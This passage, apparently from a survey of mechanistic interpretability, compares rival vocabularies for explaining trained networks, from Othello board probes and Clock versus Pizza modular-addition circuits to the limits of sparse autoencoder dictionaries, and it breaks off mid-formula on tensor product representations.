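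Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied the same trained network in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Wattenberg had also worked on the first study. This time the probes classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"), and a linear probe was almost perfectly accurate.

| Study | Labels | Probe | Lowest error |
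|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | black, white, empty | linear | 20.4% |
| Li and colleagues | black, white, empty | non-linear | 1.7% |
| Nanda and colleagues | black, white, empty | linear | 25.0% |
| Nanda and colleagues | black, white, empty | non-linear | 1.3% |
| Nanda and colleagues | mine, theirs, empty | linear | 0.4% |

The old labels failed because a disc's colour combines two facts. A disc is black if it is mine and black is about to move, or if it is theirs and white is about to move. This is a form of exclusive-or, which a linear probe cannot compute from two separate directions. A linear probe can still identify empty squares, which are about 53% of all squares. If it classified the colour of the rest correctly half the time, it would score about 76%, close to the 75% that Nanda and colleagues measured.

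For anyone who knows whose turn it is, the colour labels and the labels "mine" and "theirs" are interchangeable in the way that Goodman's "green" and "grue" are. But only "mine" and "theirs" match directions in the network's activations, which is a reason to prefer them. The rules of the game may explain the match. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that working out which moves are legal requires knowing which player owns each disc, not its colour. That study found similar accuracy with "mine" and "theirs", and linear probes succeeded even on a one-layer version of the network.

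#### What the interventions added

Both groups checked that the network used the information their probes had found. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the non-linear probe's output changed for one square. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves included and legal moves missed as errors. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that cannot arise in legal play, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

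Nanda and colleagues needed only to add a direction to the activations at each layer. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, they added the "mine" direction for that square. This left 0.10 errors on average, about the same as the non-linear method's 0.12, compared with 2.72 with no intervention. Their linear method did better at removing a disc, with 0.02 errors against 0.11.

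The new labels were more useful for finding out how the network worked. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves and others that attend only to the opponent's. In terms of black and white, such a head would appear to switch colours every turn. They also found a direction for discs that the latest move had flipped. Subtracting it for one flipped disc reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49.

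Neither vocabulary covers the whole network. From about halfway through a game, the network often had all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has a simpler method for late positions, where few squares are empty and most of those may be legal moves. They did not identify the method, which might use a property that none of their probes tested for, such as "surrounded by mine".

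In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the board layout. This is further evidence that such networks represent a board, but it does not support any particular set of labels.

The Othello result is evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, but it also reveals a weakness in how people state the hypothesis. Nanda and colleagues imagine a model of physics with a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects. A researcher looking for distance would call the representation non-linear, while one looking for squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law of gravitation, would call it linear. A linear probe may therefore fail because the researcher named the wrong feature, and a non-linear probe can hide that mistake by successfully predicting the wrong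 feature.

### Modular addition: clocks and pizzas

Researchers have explained the network that adds by rotation, mentioned in the first section, in at least three ways. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add whole numbers modulo 113, so that 112 + 1 gives 0. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs, and it eventually got almost all the others right.

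In their account, the network places each number *a* on a circle at the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113. The whole number *k* is a frequency, which sets how many times the numbers go round the circle. The method also works on a 12-hour clock. For 8 + 6 with *k* = 1, each hour is worth 30°:

1. **Place the numbers on the circle.** 8 is at 240°, or (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 is at 180°, or (−1, 0).
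2. **Add the angles by multiplying coordinates.** The cosine of the sum is (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5. The sine is (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. These are the coordinates of 60°, which is 2 o'clock.
3. **Score every possible answer.** Answer *c* gets cos(60° − 30°*c*). The correct answer, 2, scores 1, while 1 and 3 each score 0.87 and 8 scores −1.

With 113 numbers, the answers on either side of the correct one would score 0.998, so one frequency barely separates them from it. The network therefore adds up scores from several frequencies. On the 12-hour clock, a second circle with *k* = 5 gives the answers 1 and 3 a score of −0.87, which cancels their score from the first circle. The correct answer now scores 2 in total, and no other answer scores more than 1.

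Nanda and colleagues found that their network used five frequencies. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variation in its output scores. Removing those frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies improved it slightly. Tests for exclusive-or gates or ordinary carrying would not have suggested any of these experiments.

#### A second algorithm on the same circle

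Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the Clock and argued that some similar networks use a different one. They trained transformers to add modulo 59 and, in some, kept the attention weights the same for every input. The Clock has to multiply coordinates of the two numbers, and attention is the part of the network best suited to that.

Their alternative, the Pizza, averages the two points instead. On the 12-hour circle, 8 + 6 equals 2, and the midpoint between 8 and 6 is (−0.75, −0.43), in the direction of 210°. For 1 + 1, which also equals 2, the midpoint is at 30°. These directions are opposite, so both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre, as does the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 2. The network then only has to find which line the midpoint is closest to, which it can do with absolute values that an MLP can compute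 easily.

The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 4 and 10 is the centre of the circle, which lies on every line. This weakness appears in the formulas for the score of answer *c*:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor makes Pizza scores smaller when the two numbers are farther apart on the circle. Zhong and colleagues isolated individual circles in a network with fixed attention and compared the network's scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation and the Clock formula about 75%. In a network with ordinary attention, the score of the correct answer did not depend on *a* − *b* in this way.

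Without the Pizza formula as an alternative, a 75% fit could easily have been taken for a success, since that level of fit is typical of circuits in language models. The Pizza formula showed that the error had a pattern.

Even these two terms covered only a minority of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained. Their main comparison included only networks that arranged the numbers in circles, which were 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left those for later work.

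#### Attempts to unify the two

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) proposes a vocabulary from number theory that covers both methods. On a 12-hour clock, an hour's remainders after division by 3 and by 4 identify it. For example, 8 + 6 = 14 leaves a remainder of 2 in both cases, and the only hour that does the same is 2. A set of all the hours with the same remainder for one of these divisors is called a coset. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that a coset for 3 and a coset for 4 have exactly one hour in common, because 3 and 4 share no factor and multiply to 12.

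A prime number such as 59 cannot be split up like this. McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets, groups of numbers that lie close together on the circle for a given frequency. In their account, each neuron in the first layer responds when the answer is in one such group, and the network outputs the number that best fits all the groups.

They tested this on MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. First-layer neurons in all of them closely matched the sum of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b* with the same frequency. In MLPs, they could replace every neuron with waves of this kind without losing accuracy. In transformers, later layers also needed waves in *a* + *b*. As their theory predicted, the number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the modulus. When the modulus was 66, networks learned frequencies that produce exact cosets more often than other frequencies.

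These predictions could have failed, so the new vocabulary would not fit every possible result. But it is general partly because it leaves out detail. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to a general search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. A Clock and a Pizza could both be implementations of their algorithm, so this account alone does not show that Zhong and colleagues were wrong to distinguish them.

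In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers make the stronger claim that the Clock does not arise naturally. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, and grouped all the neurons with the same frequency instead of studying neurons one at a time. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in such a group, and the activations filled a disc, which averaging should produce, rather than the circle that the Clock should produce.

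Their own measurements still show differences. Zhong and colleagues had measured how similarly the output responds to small changes in each of the two inputs. The responses should be much the same in a Pizza but not in a Clock. On this measure, networks with fixed and ordinary attention differed strongly on average, although the scores of some individual networks overlapped. A few neurons in networks with ordinary attention also computed a wave in *a* + *b* in the first layer, as the Clock would. The disc accounts for most of the variation in the activations, but the small remainder may still affect the answer.

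The original account is still in use despite the dispute. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (October 2026) takes the Clock as the known mechanism and builds a "multilingual" version of the task on it.

#### Relabelling numbers for multiplication

Modular multiplication is another example of how labels can hide structure. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026), earlier researchers found that transformers trained on this task use "all frequencies", with no clear pattern like the one for addition. Nguyen extends the analysis of modular addition to multiplication. The title refers to the discrete logarithm, which relabels numbers so that multiplication becomes addition.

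Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, because 9 and 27 leave remainders of 2 and 6. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their exponents, called discrete logarithms, to get 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5. A network that multiplies can use a single wave that looks regular when the numbers are ordered by exponent. In the usual order 1, 2, 3, …, the same wave looks irregular, and a Fourier transform spreads it across nearly all frequencies. A researcher who kept the usual order could therefore miss the network's structure.

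### Group composition: matrices and cosets

Combining card shuffles is harder than adding hours because the order of the shuffles matters. Researchers have trained networks with one hidden layer to take two shuffles of five cards and output the single shuffle equivalent to doing one after the other. There are 120 possible shuffles, so there are 14,400 pairs.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained these networks using representation theory, a branch of mathematics that describes operations such as shuffles as matrices. Multiplying two of the matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. The paper argues that the network learns matrices for the two shuffles, multiplies them and compares the result with the matrix for each possible answer. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, so this account generalises the Clock.

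Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the same set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* but reached a different conclusion. They noticed that a neuron's input took only a few distinct values, and that all the shuffles in certain sets produced the same value. These sets are again cosets, such as the set of all shuffles that move the card in place 5 to place 1.

One of their neurons tests whether the combined shuffle belongs to this set. The first shuffle moves the card in place 5 to some other place, or leaves it where it is. The second shuffle brings a card from some place to place 1. The card that started in place 5 ends up in place 1 only if those two places are the same. Each shuffle adds a number to the neuron's input:

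| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shuffle moves the card from place 5 to here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Second shuffle moves the card from here to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The two numbers cancel if and only if the places match. If the first shuffle moves the card to place 4 and the second brings the card in place 4 to place 1, the total is 2 − 2 = 0. If the second instead brings the card in place 2 to place 1, the total is 2 + 2 = 4 and the neuron fires. Neurons of this type output zero for negative totals, so detecting those requires a second neuron with the signs reversed. The results for all 25 combinations of starting and finishing places are enough to identify the whole shuffle.

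Evidence from the networks' parameters and activations supported both explanations, and Stander and colleagues also ran causal experiments. They report that it took extensive effort to work out why the two teams had reached different conclusions about the same networks, even though mathematicians understand the task completely.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that both groups had overlooked. The network does use the matrices, which the coset account had missed, but only through their effect on a small, finite set of vectors. Each matrix rearranges the vectors within this set, which the matrix account had not identified. For shuffles of four cards, one such set consists of the four corners of a tetrahedron. Each neuron's input depends on where particular vectors end up. Because each vector can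 move only to positions in the set, the input takes only a few values, which explains the cosets.

#### Compact proofs

Researchers might disagree about which of these three explanations is the most natural. Wu and colleagues compare them by how much each one helps to prove about the network's accuracy. They use a method introduced by Gross and colleagues, in which a program called a verifier takes the network's parameters and an explanation and returns a lower bound on the network's true accuracy. The bound holds even if the explanation is wrong.

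Anyone can write two simple verifiers that need no explanation. One always returns 0%, which is true but useless. The other runs the network on all 14,400 pairs and returns its exact accuracy, but this takes the longest. A good explanation should allow a verifier to return a high figure in less time. The verifier works in three steps:

1. It uses the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
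2. It calculates how far the correct answer's score is ahead of the others in the idealised network.
3. It calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is too large for such differences to overturn, the real network must be correct on that input.

The explanation can save time in the second step because the idealised network treats all pairs of shuffles alike, apart from a change of labels. The correct answer therefore leads by the same margin for every pair. If the explanation is wrong, the idealised network differs greatly from the real one, and the verifier returns a low figure rather than a false guarantee.

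With Wu and colleagues' explanation, the verifier ran three times faster than checking every pair, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on five-card shuffles. Using only the two earlier explanations, they could not get a useful guarantee faster than by checking every pair.

This test does not depend on whether someone finds matrices or cosets more elegant. It resembles a description-length measure, but it uses the verifier's running time instead of the length of the explanation, and the gap between guaranteed and true accuracy instead of the length of the error corrections. It also penalises vagueness, because a verifier cannot use an explanation that doesn't specify what each part of the network computes.

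The test still depends on judgement, because a person has to turn each explanation into a verifier. A cleverer translation of the coset account might have produced a better guarantee. More than half of the networks also have no 95% guarantee, which could mean that the explanation was incomplete for them or that the limits in the third step were too loose. Two different explanations could also produce equally good guarantees, in which case the test would give no reason to prefer either.

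The method has been most successful on very small tasks. Wu and colleagues mention proofs for a network that finds the largest of four numbers, and work on modular addition by Yip and colleagues, who described the neurons as carrying out numerical integration (estimating the area under a curve by adding up strips). This let them calculate a limit on the network's error in linear time. Neither the Clock nor the Pizza explanation involves integration, so the demand for a proof led to a new vocabulary as well as a way to compare existing ones.

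### Addition in language models: a helix or many heuristics

Language models learn addition alongside everything else, so the mechanisms they use for it are harder to isolate. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) described these mechanisms neuron by neuron. They found neurons that respond to simple patterns, such as one of the numbers being in a certain range, and raise the scores of answers consistent with the pattern. They argued that a model gets the right answer by combining many of these heuristics rather than using a general algorithm.

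In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) instead described how a model represents whole numbers. They found that numbers lie along a helix, which combines a straight line for size with circles for repeating properties such as the last digit. They proposed that models use a version of the Clock to combine the helices of the two numbers into the helix of the answer. When they intervened on the helix, the models' answers changed as this account predicts.

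The heuristic and helix descriptions conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a neuron fires most strongly when the sum is 5, 15, 25 and so on. One researcher could call this the heuristic "the answer ends in 5", and another the peak of a wave that repeats every ten numbers. Both describe the same activations. The difference matters for explaining how the neurons work together, because the helix account predicts a single organised pattern across them and the heuristic account does not require one.

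Researchers could tell the two accounts apart by replacing a model's neurons with ideal waves in one version and simple on/off rules in another, then comparing how many of the model's answers each version preserves. The two descriptions would need to be equally long. Controlling the output through a direction would not be enough, as the false carry in Llama showed.

### Describing attention heads by what they move

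Researchers can also change vocabulary by choosing a different kind of concept. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) built searchable catalogues of the parts of three networks. The entries for the two image networks record which properties of a picture each part responds to, such as "smiling" or "dog". The entries for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small record how each head routes information, such as by attending to the previous token, copying tokens or continuing repeated patterns.

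Chouman and colleagues used the catalogue to look for heads involved in indirect object identification. It returned 30 heads, including five of the seven known "name movers" in layers 7 to 9, heads that copy the recipient's name to the output. Thirty heads picked at random would include one or two of the seven on average.

This suggests that routing concepts suit attention heads, as in the earlier example of the previous-token head. But the list of name movers came from researchers who had classified heads largely by how they attend, so we should expect some agreement. Using the catalogue to find heads that match a description someone already has in mind is also easier than discovering an unknown mechanism.

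### Why published cases cannot give a success rate

The Othello comparison is the strongest evidence here that vocabulary alone can matter. Nanda and colleagues kept the network and probe type the same but changed the labels, and the lowest error fell from 25% to 0.4%. In the other cases, the second group usually changed the methods too. Wu and colleagues could also study two earlier explanations before writing their own, so part of their improvement may have come from taking another look rather than using new terms.

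These cases don't show how often a new vocabulary helps. A researcher who relabels the board and finds that the probes do no better has little to publish, so most unsuccessful attempts go unreported. To estimate a success rate, researchers would have to choose the networks and vocabularies in advance and report every result. Board games would be an easy place to start, because a program can calculate hundreds of alternative labels for each square and train the same kind of linear probe on each.

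## Tests of what feature dictionaries can represent

In the Othello and group composition studies, researchers had to think of new terms before they could make sense of the network. Feature dictionaries are meant to remove that step, because training finds the entries without anyone naming a concept in advance. But the researcher still chooses the rule for combining entries, a sparse sum of fixed directions, and that rule affects which concepts can have their own entry.

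### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation *h* into a list of strengths *z*, one for each entry in the dictionary. The decoder then adds up the entries in those proportions to produce an approximation *ĥ*:

*z* = σ(*W*_enc *h* + *b*_enc)

*ĥ* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ + *b*_dec

Each *d* is an entry, which is a fixed direction. The matrix *W*_enc and the offset *b*_enc give every entry a score for the current activation, and the function σ turns most of those scores into zeros. Training adjusts both parts to minimise a loss:

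loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ · *S*(*z*)

The first term is the squared error of the approximation. *S* measures how far from sparse the strengths are, often by adding them up, and λ sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy. The entries have a fixed length because otherwise training could shrink the strengths by lengthening the entries.

This loss measures simplicity but does not count the size of the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the consequence with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six entries can describe any coloured shape, but a larger dictionary may learn nine, one for each combination.

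Nine entries, one for each combination of colour and shape, give a lower total strength than separate entries for colours and shapes. Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation for a blue square is their sum. Two separate entries reproduce it with strengths of 1 and 1, a total of 2. A single "blue square" entry of length 1, pointing halfway between them, reproduces it equally well with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. With ten colours and ten shapes, minimising total strength would replace 20 entries with 100.

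### The geometry that each encoder assumes

SAEs differ mainly in the function σ. Suppose four entries have scores of 3, 1, −2 and 0.5. A ReLU encoder replaces negative scores with zero, which leaves 3, 1, 0 and 0.5. A JumpReLU encoder also replaces scores below a threshold with zero, so a threshold of 0.8 leaves 3, 1, 0 and 0. A TopK encoder keeps only the *k* highest scores, for a fixed *k*, so a *k* of 1 leaves 3, 0, 0 and 0.

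*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) showed that all three functions are made of projections, which replace a list of scores with the nearest list in a permitted set, such as the lists with no negative numbers. The permitted set determines where in the space of activations an entry can be active. An entry can match a concept only if the concept's activations fill a region whose shape the set allows.

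| Encoder | Permitted strengths | Assumption about each concept |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | None negative | A flat boundary separates it from all the others |
| JumpReLU | None negative, and none between zero and the threshold | A flat boundary separates it from all the others |
| TopK | None negative, and at most *k* above zero | It differs from the others in direction, and has as many dimensions as they do |

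A network might store temperature along one direction, from cold to hot. A single boundary can separate "hot" from everything else but cannot isolate "lukewarm", which has colder activations on one side and hotter ones on the other. So even if a network stores a property linearly, as the linear representation hypothesis says, a ReLU entry may be unable to pick out some values of that property.

Hindupur and colleagues tested the encoders on artificial data in which each concept was a cluster of points. They gave each entry an F1 score, which is 1 if the entry is active on every example of the concept and on nothing else. In two dimensions, ReLU and JumpReLU entries scored 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could isolate, but at most 0.5 on a cluster that no flat boundary could isolate. TopK entries scored fairly badly on both.

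Another data set had five concepts with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of the variation within a concept only when *k* was larger than the number of dimensions in that concept. The other encoders can use more entries for some inputs than for others, and they passed 80% on nearly every concept.

The researchers also designed an encoder for data with both properties. SpaDE scores each entry by the distance between the activation and a reference point, and makes the strengths add up to one. It scored 1 on both two-dimensional clusters, but the researchers built it for such data, so the tests on real networks are more informative. In a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, the best SpaDE entries matched parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. In DINOv2, an image network, SpaDE had the best-matching entries for all ten classes of picture,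 and the match was perfect for four of them, including French horns and petrol pumps.

Parts of speech are mutually exclusive, and so are picture classes, but many concepts in a language model are not. SpaDE also sometimes split a single concept into smaller clusters.

These scores are for single entries, and a concept without its own entry may still be recoverable from several entries together. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) counted an input as belonging to a concept only if every entry in a chosen group was active. For a cluster surrounded by others, the F1 score was 0.405 with one ReLU entry and 0.887 with seven. With TopK, the score rose from 0.441 with one entry to 0.958 with three.

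The decoder adds entries together and has no logical AND for requiring several at once, so Zhang and colleagues extended the combining rules to include one. They also proved that, even with AND, a group of ReLU entries can isolate a concept exactly only if no other activations lie between examples of that concept. For example, if one concept formed a ring around another, no number of ReLU entries joined by AND could separate the ring from its centre.

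### Curved features

Some concepts vary continuously, and networks often store them along a curve or curved surface, called a manifold. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B for years, colours, temperatures and days of the week. These manifolds affect the model's output. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the typical position for Wednesday to the one for Thursday, the probabilities of related words changed smoothly.

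They distinguish three ways in which a dictionary can represent a manifold:

- **Capture.** A small, fixed group of entries supplies coordinates for the whole shape, as east and north do for a map.
- **Shattering.** Separate entries cover separate stretches of the shape, and few of them are active together.
- **Dilution.** Many entries cover overlapping stretches, and no small group accounts for the whole.

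In an artificial test with 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, TopK dictionaries came closest to capture when about four entries could be active at once. With fewer or more, the dictionaries fragmented the shapes. Bhalla and colleagues also trained five types of dictionary on Llama's activations and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variation. They then added entries one at a time and measured how much of each manifold the chosen entries could reproduce. This amount kept rising well after the number of entries exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupied, so these dictionaries showed dilution.

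Most dictionaries had some entries for years that responded to the last digit, and so became active once every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. Someone who looked only at a last-digit entry would see a list of dates ten years apart and might not guess that the entry was part of a timeline.

All the information about the year may still be present, because a dictionary that reproduces the activations also reproduces their shape. Bhalla and colleagues recovered some of the shapes by grouping entries whose activity was statistically linked, positively or negatively, but failed when they grouped entries that point in similar directions. With no prior information about the manifolds for temperature and colour, their method rediscovered both, and it also found an unfamiliar one for the degree of measurement error in scientific text. They regard the grouping as a workaround,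 because entries that take part in several shapes make the groups harder to separate.

#### Counting characters to place line breaks

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explained one mechanism in both vocabularies. The paper studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's language model, continues text whose lines have a maximum width. If that width is 50 characters and the current line has 42, a space and an eight-letter word will not fit, so the next token should be a line break. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to work out the character count.

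The average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions contain 95% of their variation. A linear probe could predict the count with an *R*² of 0.985 even though the model does not store it along a straight line. Replacing only the part of an activation in those six dimensions with the average for another count changed where the model inserted a line break.

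In a dictionary with ten million entries, ten described the character count. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters and the next between about 45 and 65, so a count of 50 activated both. Two or three neighbouring entries at a time reproduced the curve closely, with slight kinks.

Ten directions describe the count alone almost as well as a curve that bends through six dimensions. The dictionary's disadvantage appears when the model compares the count with the line width, which has its own curve and its own entries. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that rotate one curve until it lines up with the other at a particular offset, so that each head responds when the end of the line is a certain distance away. In dictionary terms, the same step is a table of interactions between count entries and width entries, which would have 100 cells if the width also had ten entries. The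 researchers call the extra length of this description a "complexity tax".

A feature dictionary can make a mechanism easier to discover even when it makes the mechanism longer to describe, as it did here. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and interventions without a dictionary and made little progress. They had not known to distinguish the current count from the line width, had not expected the model to store the width where it did, and had started with probes designed to find a single straight line. They then used the dictionary's entries to identify the right quantities, but only after testing those entries on artificially wrapped text.

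This success relied on a quantity that researchers can easily vary, since they can wrap text at any width. Most abstract concepts have no obvious scale. Automatic labels can be wrong even for position in a line, as Sinii and Balagansky (2026) found in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* when they looked for the same representation in openly available models and compared the position entries with their machine-written descriptions. Another response is to change the primitive. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses subspaces where ordinary dictionaries use single directions.

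### Are the entries the model's own units?

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). Researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would have all three properties.

#### Dictionaries of different sizes

To test whether feature dictionaries are complete, Leask and colleagues trained eight of them on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 entries, and inserted entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. An entry that repeats something the smaller dictionary already contains raises the reconstruction error, because that part is added twice, so a drop in error means the entry supplied something missing. Many entries lowered the error, which shows that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete and not just coarser.

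To test whether entries are atomic, they trained a second SAE on the entries of the first. It broke an entry for Einstein into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. The parts resembled entries in smaller dictionaries, which suggests larger dictionaries had combined them, as in the example of the blue square.

However, an entry with parts may still be a unit that the model uses. For example, a model could have one mechanism that retrieves facts about Einstein and another that responds to any scientist. An account of the model should then include both "Einstein" and "scientist", even though the "Einstein" direction contains the "scientist" direction. Adding both at full strength would count "scientist" twice. The difficulty then comes from requiring one list of entries to serve every mechanism that uses the activation.

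#### Dictionaries from different random seeds

Even dictionaries of the same size, trained on the same data, can contain different entries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the parameters' starting values. They matched the entries of two dictionaries as closely as possible and counted a pair as shared if both its encoder and decoder directions were close. Two dictionaries of about 32,000 entries trained on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their entries. Dictionaries of 131,000 entries trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

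Training more dictionaries filled the gaps only slowly. When nine dictionaries were trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the entries in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Some of those entries had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the closest entry in a dictionary trained with another seed had no comparable meaning. A single dictionary will therefore lack interpretable features that another run would have found.

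The overlap depends on the method. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that dictionaries shared more than 90% of their entries, but those studies used smaller dictionaries and ReLU encoders. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU encoders to be more stable than TopK encoders. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a reason to worry less about the entries that change between seeds. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, they estimated how likely each entry was to reappear under a new seed, across several models, layers and types of SAE. The entries that reappeared carried most of the information needed to reproduce the activations and the model's predictions. The unstable entries mostly responded to rare surface details of the text, and each had little effect on its own.

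In an artificial model with known features, Gerasimov and colleagues found that dictionaries trained with different seeds could find the same subspace but divide it into different entries. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that dictionaries may disagree for a similar reason, because a curve can be divided in many equally good ways. If so, part of the disagreement is only notational, like rewriting the numbers inside one block in Zaghw and colleagues' result. In the line-break study, however, dictionaries of different sizes divided the character-count curve in much the same way. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this is because the start of the line gives every dictionary the same fixed starting point.

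How much two dictionaries agree depends on what researchers compare. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) argues for comparing individual entries, groups of entries and whole dictionaries, because each comparison can give a different answer. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that a dictionary can function well without having reproducible features, so performance is a poor substitute for these comparisons.

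#### Twenty-six letters in 36 dictionaries

Most concepts have unclear boundaries, which makes it hard to say whether a dictionary entry matches one, but the first letter of a token is an exception. Zhang and colleagues tested 36 dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model, on 168,964 tokens. For each dictionary and letter, they found the most selective entry that was active on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with that letter.

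Only 5% of the 936 dictionary-letter pairs had an entry that roughly matched the letter. The share was 9% for TopK dictionaries and 2% for ReLU dictionaries. Choosing the entry with the best F1 score instead also gave 5%. The most common case, at 55% of pairs, was an entry that was active on nearly all of the letter's tokens but on 2.7 times as many tokens in total. The entry for *b*, for example, was also active on "getBean" and "listBox".

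Zhang and colleagues conclude that these entries mean roughly "the letter near the start", but even that description fits poorly. None of the simple rules they tried had an F1 score above 0.65 on the full vocabulary. A language model's rule for the *b* entry scored 0.93 on a small set of held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the full vocabulary, so testing on the small set alone would have made the entry look well understood.

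A linear probe trained to recognise first letters helps to separate two reasons why an entry might miss a token. If it succeeds where the entry fails, the model had the information and the entry did not pick it up. Median results depended on how the entry related to the letter:

| Entry | Share of the letter's tokens it missed | Probe's accuracy on those tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly matches the letter | 18% | 81% |
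| Covers the letter and extra tokens | 3% | 36% |
| Also covers another letter | 22% | 93% |

In the first and last rows, the entry usually missed information that was present. In the middle row, the few missed tokens were mostly foreign words whose first letter the model encoded weakly, so the dictionary did not cause these misses.

Some of the missing information was elsewhere in the dictionary. In one TopK dictionary of about 4,000 entries, the entry for *s* missed 682 test tokens. On 306 of them, a different entry activated instead, one that responded to "st" anywhere in a token, as in "RestController". Researchers call this absorption and have usually described it as a narrow concept taking over cases from a broader one that contains it. Zhang and colleagues found that the two entries almost always overlap without either containing the other. About half the tokens that activate an absorbing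 entry do not begin with the letter.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) compared TopK dictionaries with dictionaries trained on concept labels. The concepts were words in particular grammatical positions, such as "actor" as a subject. Both kinds of dictionary reproduced the activations well, but the TopK entries matched the concepts less closely. This is expected, since TopK training did not use the labels, but it confirms that a dictionary can have low reconstruction error without its entries matching the intended concepts.

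These results don't prove that the model uses first letters as units. A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so the model could be using something closer to "the letter near the start" than to the human category. The 5% figure measures how often a dictionary matches human vocabulary, and people need that match when they search a dictionary for a named concept.

Combining entries can also reveal concepts that no single entry represents. Zhang and colleagues examined 120 pairs of entries that were active together unusually often, and a short rule described the overlap well in 31% of cases. In one pair, one entry responded to translations and forms of "add" and the other to verbs for sorting and arranging. Both were active on verbs meaning add, insert, attach or delete, a concept that has no entry of its own.

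### Multiplying instead of adding

A sum has a more basic limitation, which is that it ignores order. If an activation is the sum of one direction for "cats", one for "chase" and one for "dogs", it is the same for "cats chase dogs" as for "dogs chase cats". Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) test a solution that Paul Smolensky, one of the paper's authors, proposed in 1990. A structure consists of fillers, such as words, and roles, such as subject and object. Each filler and each role has its own vector, and multiplication binds them together:

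activation = *W*(*f*₁ ⊗ *r*₁ + *f*₂ ⊗ *r*₂ + …) + *b*

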